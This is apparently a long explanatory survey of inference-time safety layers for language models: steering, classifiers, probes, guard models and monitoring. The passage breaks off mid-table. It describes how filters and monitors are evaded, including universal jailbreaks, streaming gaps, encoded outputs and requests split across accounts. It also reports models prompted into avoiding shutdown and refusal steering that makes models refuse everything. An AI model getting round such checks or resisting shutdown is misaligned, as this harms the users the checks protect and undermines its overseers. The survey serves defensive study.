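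*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) avoids assumptions about future prompts by bounding the chance of harmful output for one fixed prompt at a time. But users can type a different prompt, which the bound doesn't cover, and the method also relies on a classifier to recognise harm.

In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), a guard model advises the main model (soft control) instead of blocking it (hard control). The paper proves that this is exactly as safe as a hard block if the software forces the main model to refuse when told to. Without that constraint, there is an extra risk, limited by how often the main model fails to follow the advice.

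### Adding vectors to activations

Activation steering replaces the activations *h* at a chosen layer with *h* + *a* × *v*, where *v* is a vector associated with some behaviour and *a* is again the strength. Developers typically find *v* by running the model on pairs of prompts that differ in the behaviour and averaging the differences in activations. During generation, the method needs only an addition at each token, with no second model.

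A steering vector rarely changes only one behaviour. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models and measured 67 behaviours in each. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and measured behaviours showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for a random vector. Two behaviours could also affect each other in opposite directions. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Ong and colleagues had to limit the steering strength for each behaviour because steering too strongly often produces degenerate text.

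A developer who checks only standard capability tests might miss these effects. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested five steering methods on nine aspects of safety and found that scores for social behaviours, such as not flattering the user, fell by up to 76%. Average changes in reasoning stayed below 2%.

The obvious safety application is to steer a model towards refusing, but Siu and colleagues didn't test this because earlier work had shown that it makes models refuse everything. Conditional steering is meant to avoid this by adding the vector only when the activations suggest a harmful request. Siu and colleagues found that it usually reduced side effects but didn't eliminate them. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several conditional methods, which depend on a trigger that can misfire. In one comparison in *AlphaSteer* (2025), a conditional method failed every maths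 problem because it treated the problems as malicious. AlphaSteer learns a correction designed to leave harmless prompts almost unchanged, and its scores on four tests of usefulness were nearly identical to the unsteered model's.

Steering for other purposes can weaken a model's existing refusals. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors for traits such as openness on six models. Depending on the trait, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer) rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50. The shifts were usually below 15 points for plain requests and larger when prompts included simple jailbreaks. Xiong and colleagues found similar damage from vectors meant only to make models more compliant with harmless requests or better at producing JSON.

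It's unclear whether developers can predict this damage by looking at the vector. Li, Fastowski and colleagues found that, under one type of jailbreak, a vector's similarity to the model's internal "refusal direction" explained at least 85% of the variation in five of the six models. Ong and colleagues found no such relationship between similarity and refusal, and concluded that low similarity isn't evidence that a vector is safe. Their tests used no jailbreaks and shared only one model with the other study.

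A later study, Li and Kasneci's *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (2026), suggests that much of the damage is avoidable. They searched for the part of each vector that weakens refusals and removed it. The table shows the average attack success rate across three steered behaviours and seven types of test, including jailbreaks they hadn't used in the search.

| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Corrected vector |
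|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 2.3% |

The corrected vectors mostly kept their intended effect. Compared with the original vectors, they raised false refusals of harmless but sensitive-sounding questions by at most about four points. Li and Kasneci had to constrain the search to achieve this. On one Llama vector, a version that optimized only for safety raised false refusals by about 50 points. The search is also not guaranteed to find the best correction, so a developer would need to test each new vector.

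### The case for steering

Proponents of steering mostly compare it with retraining. Einbinder and colleagues point out that fine-tuning is expensive, can damage a model's other abilities, and has to be repeated whenever the model or the objective changes. A developer can adjust a steering layer by changing one number. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds that a team that can't afford to retrain a 70-billion-parameter model may still be able to train a guide with 1 or 7 billion parameters.

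Steering methods differ in how much computation and time they add. Contrastive decoding roughly doubles the computation if the two models it compares are similar in size, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Speculative methods can recover some of the added time. In *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025) cut the delay of reward-guided generation by up to 28% on reasoning problems.

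Steering can also give the user something better than a blocked answer, since it changes what the model writes instead of stopping it. Its side effects are becoming easier to manage. Without steering the model first, Ong and colleagues could predict whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour in 68% to 78% of flagged cases.

These are good reasons to use steering to reduce risk. In the best result from Einbinder and colleagues, the share of answers rated harmful fell from 24% to 6.5%, which would matter a lot to a service whose users mostly mean no harm. But a malicious user of the kind Anderson described could keep trying until the model gave a harmful answer.

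Adjustability can also help attackers as well as developers. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, distinguishes authorised steerability, which lets developers obtain the behaviour they intend, from unauthorised steerability, which lets attackers obtain behaviour the developers forbid. Safety requires high authorised steerability and security requires low unauthorised steerability, but similar techniques often provide both. His tests used short additions to the prompt instead of vectors. One model showed behaviours such as avoiding shutdown 2.82% of the time with an instruction against them and 81.69% of the time with an instruction encouraging them.

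## Output filters and conversation classifiers

Unlike a steering layer that adjusts scores, an output filter allows or denies a response before or during delivery. It can also base that decision on the response's meaning, which token masks can't do. But a trained classifier makes the decision, so the filter also enforces the classifier's mistakes.

The best-documented filters are Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., January 2025) described the original version, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) described a redesign a year later. Nearly all the authors work at Anthropic, so these are mostly a developer's reports on its own product, though outsiders did much of the adversarial testing.

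The main target is the universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on most harmful requests in a domain. Sharma and colleagues reason that a novice needs detailed answers to many questions and can't tell when one is wrong. If a weapon takes ten steps and an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer on each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. By this standard, a filter can occasionally let a harmful answer through and still succeed, whereas Anderson's monitor had to stop every forbidden access.

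### From a written policy to a classifier

The "constitution" is a list of rules in plain English that describes permitted and restricted content. The one for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. It restricts help with acquiring, purifying or scaling up production of certain chemicals. Training then goes roughly as follows:

1. A language model without safety training writes questions in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
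2. Another model removes any accidental refusals from this material.
3. Software translates and paraphrases the examples and combines them with known jailbreaks, so that the same content appears in many forms.
4. A model without safety training invents further attacks.
5. The developers add a pool of ordinary harmless text and fine-tune language models to separate harmful examples from harmless ones.

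Since no list of dangerous wordings could be complete, the developers train the classifier on a large sample and hope that it generalises to the rest. Anyone can read the constitution, but nothing guarantees that the classifier will apply it correctly to a new case. The policy can also change, as Anthropic warns about the cybersecurity classifiers on its later model Claude Fable 5.

### Stopping an answer midway

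The 2025 version used two classifiers. An input classifier read the prompt and blocked harmful requests and attempts to set up a code for the answer. An output classifier read only the answer. After each token, it estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the software cut the answer off if the estimate passed a threshold.

This makes the output classifier a truncation automaton in the sense of Ligatti and colleagues. It can halt the text but can't take back what the user has already read, and it can't resume an answer that it stopped by mistake. Sharma and colleagues built this into the training. Let *z<sub>s</sub>* be the raw score after token *s*, and let *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)) turn a score into a probability. By the end of training, the classifier's prediction after token *t* is

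*p<sub>t</sub>* = the largest *σ*(*z<sub>s</sub>*) over all tokens *s* up to *t*.

The highest score so far determines whether the answer continues, because a single score above the threshold ends it. Training on this maximum from the start can be unstable, so the developers first trained on each token's own score and gradually shifted to the maximum.

### How the 2025 version did

Two different systems produced results that people often confuse. The first was a strict prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it (red-teaming) and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. About 183 people took an active part, for an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports met that standard for all ten questions. But the prototype also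 refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

The practical version used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate from 14% to over 95% on jailbreak attempts built from techniques absent from the training data. Refusals on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the system needed 23.7% more computation. The test was automated and used a fixed set of attacks, and nobody probed the system for new weaknesses.

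Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the red-teamers' prompts and found that the filters reduced successful attacks far more than the model's own safety training did. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safety training and 14% on one with it. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%.

Further testing found universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges one from a bug bounty. Government testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found more, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Anthropic had given these testers internal documentation and live classifier scores, which ordinary attackers don't have. One of their findings led Anthropic to restructure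 the safeguards instead of patching a single flaw.

### Judging an answer together with its prompt

The 2025 design had a structural weakness because a classifier that reads only the answer cannot tell when the prompt has given harmless-looking words another meaning. Some jailbreaks exploited this, but they also made the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions while applying two jailbreaks of the general type that had beaten the old design. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The gap between the two results worried them because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's abilities less.

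Their remedy was the exchange classifier, which judges a response together with the prompt that produced it. It first assesses the prompt alone, then re-evaluates the whole exchange after each batch of tokens the model writes. The existing input classifier worked well in this role without special training. However, a larger model now had to read every answer, so the safeguards used about 50% more compute than the old pair.

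### A linear probe with a 16-token average

Much of the cost of a separate classifier comes from working out what the text means, which the main model has already done in order to write it. A linear probe reuses that work. It is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and computes a weighted sum. Let *a<sub>t</sub>* be the activations at token *t* from all the model's layers, joined into one long list. The probe's score is

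*z<sub>t</sub>* = *w* · *a<sub>t</sub>* + *b*,

where *w* holds one learned weight for each activation and *b* is a learned constant. During training, Cunningham and colleagues average the scores of the latest 16 tokens:

*z̄<sub>t</sub>* = (*z<sub>t</sub>* + *z<sub>t−1</sub>* + … + *z<sub>t−15</sub>*) / 16.

The estimated probability of harm is *σ*(*z̄<sub>t</sub>*). Averaging keeps one odd token from ending a harmless answer. If 15 tokens score −2 and one scores 10, the average is −1.25 and the estimate is 22%, whereas the high score alone would give more than 99.9%. Averaging also delays detection a little. If harmless tokens score −2, harmful ones score 2 and the threshold is zero, the software stops the answer only at the ninth harmful token in a row. This delay is unlikely to matter for weapon instructions, which are many sentences long.

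In deployment, the software uses an exponential moving average, a single number that it updates with each new score, because this is simpler than storing the last 16 scores. Training used a slightly different formula.

A second difficulty is that the training labels describe whole exchanges. If two conversations open with the same harmless lines and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the training error at each token in proportion to exp(*z̄<sub>t</sub>*), so tokens that the probe already scores as harmless hardly count. If one token has an average of 3 and another has −3, the first gets 99.8% of their combined weight. The weighting also heavily penalises a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation, which suits a filter that can't undo a stop.

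Probes take almost no compute to run. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4% of attacks. This was nearly as good as a much larger classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though the probe flagged more harmless science questions.

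### Cascades

A cascade saves money by running a cheap check on every exchange and an expensive one only on suspicious exchanges. The cheap check can raise many false alarms because it sends flagged exchanges to the expensive check instead of refusing them. Cunningham and colleagues first built one from two exchange classifiers, the smaller about a third the size of the larger. Roughly 10% of traffic reached the larger classifier, and the cascade and other engineering improvements together cut computing costs by a factor of 5.4.

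In the final system, the probe scores each exchange first. If that score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. During December 2025, Anthropic ran this system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4.

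The company presents the 0.05% refusal rate as a large improvement on the original version's 0.38%. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because Cunningham and colleagues' rebuild of the original refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The reduction in computation is clearer, since the final system needs 3.5% as much as that rebuild.

In a cascade, only the probe is always invoked. The stronger classifier never reads about 94% of exchanges, so a harmful answer reaches the user if the probe scores it low enough. Anthropic argues that attackers will find it harder to manipulate a model's activations than its text. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe and the classifier made less similar errors than two classifiers did, so combining their scores worked better than either score alone, but this helps only with exchanges that the probe escalates.

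### What the failure rates mean

Anthropic paid people to attack each of the four systems in turn. The attackers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk failure if it got the system to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk failures | Queries | One failure per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 53,000 queries |
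| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 113,000 queries |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 114,000 queries |
| Cascade with a probe (final system) | 1 | 198,000 | 198,000 queries |

The failures also differed in severity. Four attacks on the separate classifiers got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did, and it took 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme got all eight answers from either cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two classifiers, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system had one high-risk failure in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, and it took 30 hours to find.

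The last column does not give the odds that an attack will succeed, partly because the counts are small. If the final system were no better than the separate classifiers, and failures were independent, a result at least this good would still occur about 15% of the time. The trend across all four systems is stronger evidence than any single row, though the testers' questions and rewards were not the same for all four.

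More importantly, the column measures how long people searched before they found a method that worked. Once somebody has such a method, their next query will probably succeed, and so will the queries of anyone they share it with, until Anthropic notices and fixes the flaw. This differs from a hardware component that fails once in 198,000 uses, because seeing it fail once doesn't help anyone make it fail again.

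The rate also depends on who is searching. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* compared an automated red-teaming system with the company's human bounty hunters on eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 pairings of question and classifier, and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. A record of 1,700 human hours is therefore weaker evidence about a determined attacker than it seemed in January. Anthropic writes that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness" against future attackers.

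These rates also don't cover text that never reaches a classifier, such as the exchanges in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anderson still seems right that when a tiger team's attack fails, the security of the system remains unknown. The tests do show that the redesign made universal jailbreaks harder for people to find, which is valuable if most would-be attackers have little skill or patience.

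### Open guard models

Developers who run their own models can choose among guard models that others have released. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared nine defences, several of them in more than one form, using nine sets of jailbreaks aimed at Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. It measured both the share of attacks that got past the guard and the share that succeeded overall, which also required the model to comply. The table gives averages for four well-known guards.

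| Guard | What it reads | Got past the guard | Succeeded overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 23.7% |
| Prompt Guard | Prompt | 59.7% | 16.3% |
| Llama Guard | Prompt | 70.4% | 22.7% |
| Llama Guard | Prompt and answer | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| WildGuard | Prompt | 35.2% | 14.3% |
| WildGuard | Prompt and answer | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| GuardReasoner | Prompt | 28.0% | 13.5% |
| GuardReasoner | Prompt and answer | 14.1% | 14.1% |

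Even the best guard here cut the attack success rate by less than half. Llama Guard barely changed it, because the attacks it caught were mostly ones the model would have refused anyway. A developer who looked only at how many attacks a guard flags would overestimate its value. SmoothLLM, which scrambles some of the prompt's characters before the model reads it, raised the average success rate to 30.3%.

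Reading the answer as well as the prompt reduced false alarms. On harmless prompts chosen to sound harmful, WildGuard wrongly flagged more than 10% when it read only the prompt and fewer than 5% when it read both. This is consistent with the argument for exchange classifiers, although waiting for the answer always makes a guard slower. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before deciding, was the most accurate guard but also used the most memory, and its prompt-only form caused some of the longest delays.

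Wang and colleagues also combined security, delay, memory use and false alarms into one score. Prompt Guard ranked first because it is very small and fast, even though nearly 60% of attacks got past it. The ranking may help a developer with limited computing resources, but it is a poor guide to security.

The defences did worst against X-Teaming, in which another language model plans an attack over several turns of conversation and adapts to the replies. The attack succeeded 91% of the time with no guard. Only two defences lowered this rate, GradientCuff to 64% and SmoothLLM to 85%. Guards that read both sides of the conversation did no better than the rest, with the attack succeeding 95% or 96% of the time, so access to more context is evidently not enough.

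These figures are for open guards from 2025, tested on a small model, and newer guards may do better. They also aren't comparable with Anthropic's results. Wang and colleagues tested nine defences, which did not include Constitutional Classifiers, using published attacks across many kinds of harm. Anthropic's testers sought answers to a few questions about weapons and could invent their own attacks.

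### Patterns across many conversations

In February 2026, UK AISI reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack had succeeded against two deployed classifier systems, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The institute doubts that better classifiers alone will solve the problem. It recommends "batch-level" monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions instead of judging each one by itself.

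Both companies developed specific countermeasures in response. The institute's notes, which draw on checks by the two developers, also qualify the result. The method took months of research, while Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop less skilled people with less time and smaller budgets. For the OpenAI test, the researchers used accounts exempt from bans. An ordinary account would probably have lost access after so many flagged requests, which is a simple form of monitoring across traffic.

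Unlike a judgement about meaning, a rule such as "suspend an account after 20 blocked requests", which is a safety property in Schneider's sense, can be enforced exactly with a counter. The counter is also easy to verify, even if the classifier that supplies the flags isn't. But the rule works only if the company can tell which requests come from the same person, and someone with many accounts can spread requests across them.

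Finding less obvious patterns requires assessing every conversation, which would take a lot of compute with a strong classifier. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes an alternative that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each response, the software adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude returns the type of harm, if any, a priority for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

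On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures treat the stronger classifier's labels as correct, so they exclude any harm it missed. A 1% false-positive rate would mean about 10,000 false flags per million harmless conversations, which is far too many for blocking but perhaps manageable for a review that starts with the highest priorities. Zhang and colleagues say the method has already uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed.

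Anthropic aims to have a system by January 2027 that investigates attacks across many users with little or no human involvement. Such investigations can end a campaign or show developers what to fix. But self-assessment begins only after Claude has responded, so it can't block the response that revealed the attacker.

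## Whether every output passes through the check

Complete mediation requires a check on every output. For a text generator, the filter must also identify what the text means to its reader. Engineers can close most unchecked routes once they find them, but sending all text through the filter won't stop a harmful message that the filter misclassifies.

### From the sampler to the reader

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, divide a commercial AI service into five layers: the supply of models, the runtime that generates tokens, the interface that customers connect to, the application that assembles the context, and the output. In a typical public service, the provider runs the first three and a developer, often at another company, runs the application. A response then travels roughly as follows:

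1. The provider's runtime samples the tokens.
2. The provider's interface sends them to the developer, usually with a filter at this point.
3. A reseller or gateway (software that relays traffic between companies) may pass them on, sometimes with a filter of its own.
4. The developer's application shows the text to a user, saves it, or hands it to a tool, such as a program that sends email or runs code.

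A filter can check only what passes through it. The provider's filter may read a program the model writes but not the file the program later creates. A filter on the developer's chat window may read every word on the screen but none of the instructions the model sends to a tool.

Default settings also leave some output unchecked. According to the *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, Kong's gateway checks only the input unless the customer changes a setting. API7, which makes another gateway, says that some routes don't support checks on both input and output, and that it deliberately leaves some fields unchecked. On Microsoft Q&A, a support forum, a developer reported that a custom filter worked in direct tests but not when an agent called the same model. The reply suggested that the agent's path might not be enforcing the filter.

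A filter can also stop working. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* says that if the filter on Azure OpenAI, the company's hosting service for OpenAI's models, is down or too slow, the request "still completes without content filtering". The service reports success and attaches an error message, so a developer who doesn't look for that message won't know the filter didn't run. This keeps customers' products running during an outage, but a reference monitor would deny access until it could complete the check. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) rates any period when the company's output classifiers are down and harmful answers get through as worse than a period when a universal jailbreak is available. The company expected such outages to be rare.

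Some text passes because the filter has no rule about it. Anthropic's classifiers cover a small number of weapons-related uses, and Azure's main filter covers hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. A weapons classifier may check every word of an answer about tax fraud and correctly let it through, so mediation can be complete even when the policy is narrow.

### Exemptions and gaps

A gap is a failure to apply the check where the policy requires it, as when the agent skipped a custom filter. An authorised exemption is a decision that the check doesn't apply to someone. Anthropic exempts some customers with legitimate business needs by giving them models without the real-time classifiers, after manually vetting the organisation and its information security. Microsoft's *Content filtering* explains that approved customers can similarly turn off Azure's filters.

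A vetted customer, like a program exempt from a monitor's checks, becomes part of the trusted computing base. So do its employees and its API keys (the credentials its software uses to reach the model). Anthropic thinks an attacker is unlikely to win approval or steal an approved customer's key, because it monitors how these customers use the model, watches for leaked keys and imposes security requirements.

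Other cases fall in between. Azure documents that responses can go out unfiltered during an outage, but nobody decides which ones do. Azure's filters also don't apply to audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text. Deployers may also choose partial coverage to save time or money. AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* recommends ways to check generated code less often and to scan only high-risk content. Unscanned code is then safe only if the rule for identifying high-risk content is right.

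### Text that arrives before the verdict

Most chatbots stream their answers, displaying the text as the model writes it. By default, Azure holds each chunk until the filter has passed it. Customers can instead choose an asynchronous filter, which sends tokens immediately and checks them in the background. If the filter finds a violation, it stops the stream. Azure guarantees that the signal arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, which could be some 170 words of English.

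A troubleshooting entry in Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes content that "appears briefly before being retroactively flagged" as expected behaviour. Microsoft advises developers to remove such text from the screen themselves. By then the user may have read or copied it, and this remedy doesn't apply when the output goes to a program instead of a screen.

Microsoft (2023) initially limited the asynchronous filter to approved, trusted customers because some harmful text might get through. It now offers the option to all customers. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes the same choice, and AWS also holds text back by default. AWS doesn't support masking sensitive information in asynchronous mode, presumably because it can't mask what it has already sent.

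Other software doesn't offer this choice. A contributor to Drupal, a website-building system, points out in *Add streaming-aware guardrails that can buffer and evaluate content in real-time* that Drupal's AI module checks only complete answers. When an answer is streamed, the user has received all of it before the check begins.

### What it costs to hold text back

Suppose a model writes a 600-token answer at 50 tokens per second. A filter checks the text while the model keeps writing, and each check takes 0.2 seconds. The answer turns harmful at token 221 and stays harmful. Each check covers all the text so far and detects the harm once that text includes 40 harmful tokens. The table uses these invented but plausible figures to compare holding text until it passes with sending it immediately.

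| When the filter checks | Checks per full answer | Wait for first text, if held | Harmful tokens shown, if held | Harmful tokens shown, if sent at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | 1 | 12.2 seconds | 0 | 380 |
| Every 200 tokens | 3 | 4.2 seconds | 0 | 190 |
| Every 50 tokens | 12 | 1.2 seconds | 30 | 90 |
| Every token | 600 | 0.2 seconds | 39 | 50 |

With checks every 50 tokens, the check at token 250 finds only 30 harmful tokens and passes them. The check at token 300 finds 80 and stops the answer. If the software sends text to the user immediately, the model writes 10 more tokens before the result of that check arrives, so the user sees 90 harmful tokens.

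If the software sends text immediately, frequent checks help because the filter detects harmful text sooner. If the software holds each batch until it is checked, frequent checks let slightly more harmful text through because the filter has less evidence for classifying each batch. Averaged over all the places where the harm might begin, about 4 harmful tokens would escape with held batches of 200 tokens and about 16 with batches of 50. With holding, at most 39 would escape in this example, whatever the batch size. But holding text doesn't help if the filter would misclassify the complete answer.

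Checking a 600-token answer at every token also means 600 calls to the filter, which takes a lot of compute with a separate classifier but little with a linear probe. Products vary widely in how often they check. tianpan.co's *The Streaming Rollback Problem* (2026) gives the defaults for NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails as batches of 200 tokens plus 50 tokens of preceding text. The resulting 250-token window is long enough to catch a violation that straddles two batches, but not one that depends on both the start and the end of a long answer. In AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026), the default interval is only 50 characters, or about a dozen tokens.

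The safest option in the table is also the one that users would like least. F5's *Streaming support* describes a security product that returns each response as a single block, which the company concedes "breaks the real-time typing experience". Impatience with slow output can push developers toward a less safe option. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream* says users have reported fixing slow, chunky streaming on Azure by switching to the asynchronous filter. A developer could do this to make text appear more smoothly without thinking of it as a security decision.

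### A message the filter can't read

Holding every answer until it is complete would ensure that the filter checks all of it, but the filter might still not interpret it correctly. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), published a year after Anderson's study, describes this problem using the example of a customer who gives confidential data to a service program that someone else wrote. The customer wants to be sure that the program won't pass the data to the program's owner.

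Even without access to other files, the program could leak data by varying how heavily it uses the machine, which another program could detect as changes in speed. Lampson called this a covert channel because nobody intended it to carry information. The program could also encode data in its bill, which its owner has to receive. Lampson classed the bill as a legitimate channel, and an inspector who read it would see an ordinary bill. He added that a leak, unlike a wrong result, generally gives the customer no sign that anything has happened.

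A chatbot's answer is a legitimate channel in the same sense. If the user and the model share a way of interpreting the text that the filter lacks, an answer can look harmless and still convey what the policy forbids. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) bases an impossibility proof on this idea. The proof assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation to its output, that the user may know how to undo it, and that the filter receives only the transformed output.

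Suppose the filter permits a text *x* and forbids a text *y*. Some reversible transformation turns *y* into *x*, so a reader who can undo it recovers *y*. A filter that judges texts by what they convey to the reader would have to forbid *x* too. The same argument applies to every permitted text, so the filter must permit everything or forbid everything.

These assumptions are strong. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that models make mistakes when they follow complicated instructions, and that the proof doesn't cover filters that also read the prompt, as an exchange classifier does. They argue that such filters still face an undecidable problem, because no general procedure can determine from a program's text everything the program will do. They also note that this theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory. The paper gives a good reason to expect that people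 will keep finding ways to disguise forbidden text, but no estimate of how often a disguise will get past a particular filter or how much of its ability the model will keep when using one.

Filters can also misclassify text without an adversary. Microsoft trained and tested Azure's main text filters in eight languages, including English, Chinese and Portuguese, and warns that quality might vary in others.

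Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system. In principle, the customer could dictate everything the program puts into the channels, including the bill. An easier option was to accept some leakage and limit its rate. The mask that allows only the letters A to E as answers sets such a limit, since one choice among five carries at most log<sub>2</sub> 5, or about 2.3, bits, far less than a paragraph of free text can carry. A message of 2,000 bits would take at least 862 answers.

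### Harmless answers that add up

A filter might assess every answer correctly and still let out a secret that can be worked out from several answers combined. Suppose a payroll database reveals totals but never an individual's salary. One answer shows that ten employees earn $500,000 between them, and another shows that the nine who joined before this year earn $440,000. Neither total is harmful alone, but subtracting one from the other shows that the newest employee earns $60,000.

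Lampson's rules required a confined program to keep no memory between calls, so that it couldn't collect data and release it later. A language model already meets this requirement, but that doesn't help here because the user keeps the answers.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose measuring what a user learns instead of whether any single answer is forbidden. Let *p* be the probability that the user assigns to the correct answer to a forbidden question before talking to the model, and *p′* the probability afterwards. The leakage is

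*p′* × ln(*p′*/*p*).

A rise from 10% to 90% gives about 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold but gives only 0.02, because the user still has almost no idea which answer is right.

They also describe a mechanism that limits the expected leakage when a user can ask only a fixed number of questions. It sometimes returns an empty answer, more often when the real answer could reveal more. They prove that any such limit makes the model less useful, since honest users often need the same information. The mechanism would also be hard to deploy, because its formula depends on what the user already believes, which a filter cannot observe.

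Anthropic's 2025 report considers an attacker who asks seemingly harmless questions that together inform work on a weapon. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely to succeed because its classifiers are designed to block such attempts. That is plausible within a conversation whose purpose becomes clear, but much less convincing when the questions are spread across separate conversations, because a classifier that reads one exchange at a time has no access to the others.

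How much this matters depends on who combines the answers. Glukhov and colleagues (2023) observe that the user has to know how the answers fit together, and a novice may not. The novices that Anthropic worries about would therefore get less from separate answers than an expert would. This protection will weaken as software gets better at planning the work and combining the answers.

### Watching across accounts

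A deployer can look for such combinations by comparing conversations. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) considers defences that store each user's past queries and block the user once those queries together give enough evidence of misuse. These defences are weaker against someone who changes accounts, as is a rule that counts blocked requests.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, avoid this dependence by grouping conversations by content, whoever they come from. Their monitor works in three stages:

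1. An ordinary monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. The software turns the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and assigns it to the nearest cluster of similar conversations. If none is close enough, it starts a new cluster.
3. If the request scores high, or its cluster has built up enough moderately suspicious conversations, a language model reads the related conversations together and allows or refuses the request.

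At the same false-positive rates, the ordinary monitor caught nearly every attack split up within a single conversation but only about 20% of simulated cyberattacks spread across accounts. The cross-account monitor detected the spread-out attacks about 30% earlier, measured in attacker turns. Its final stage runs so rarely that about 99% of traffic had almost no extra delay. The cross-account monitor also unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of them in different accounts.

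The tests used 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and the advantage shrank as the harmless share grew. A large provider's traffic presumably has a far higher harmless share. False alarms might also be harder to avoid, because students on a computer security course could easily produce a cluster of similar, slightly suspicious requests.

Cross-account monitoring extends the check from one answer to everything the provider delivers. In Schneider's terms, if the provider treats all its traffic as one long execution, as it can, "no set of answers may together reveal this recipe" is a safety property. To enforce it, the monitor would have to block the answer that completes the set. But the user may have got the other pieces from a rival company's model, a model on their own computer or a library, none of which passes through the provider's monitor.

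## Who can remove or disable the layer

Even a filter that checks every output offers no protection once someone switches it off, and some parties can do that far more easily than others. The table uses a typical output filter as its example and distinguishes the provider, which runs the model on its own machines and sells access, from a deployer, which buys that access to build a product.

| Party | Is the filter tamper-proof against them? | Why |
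|---|---|---|
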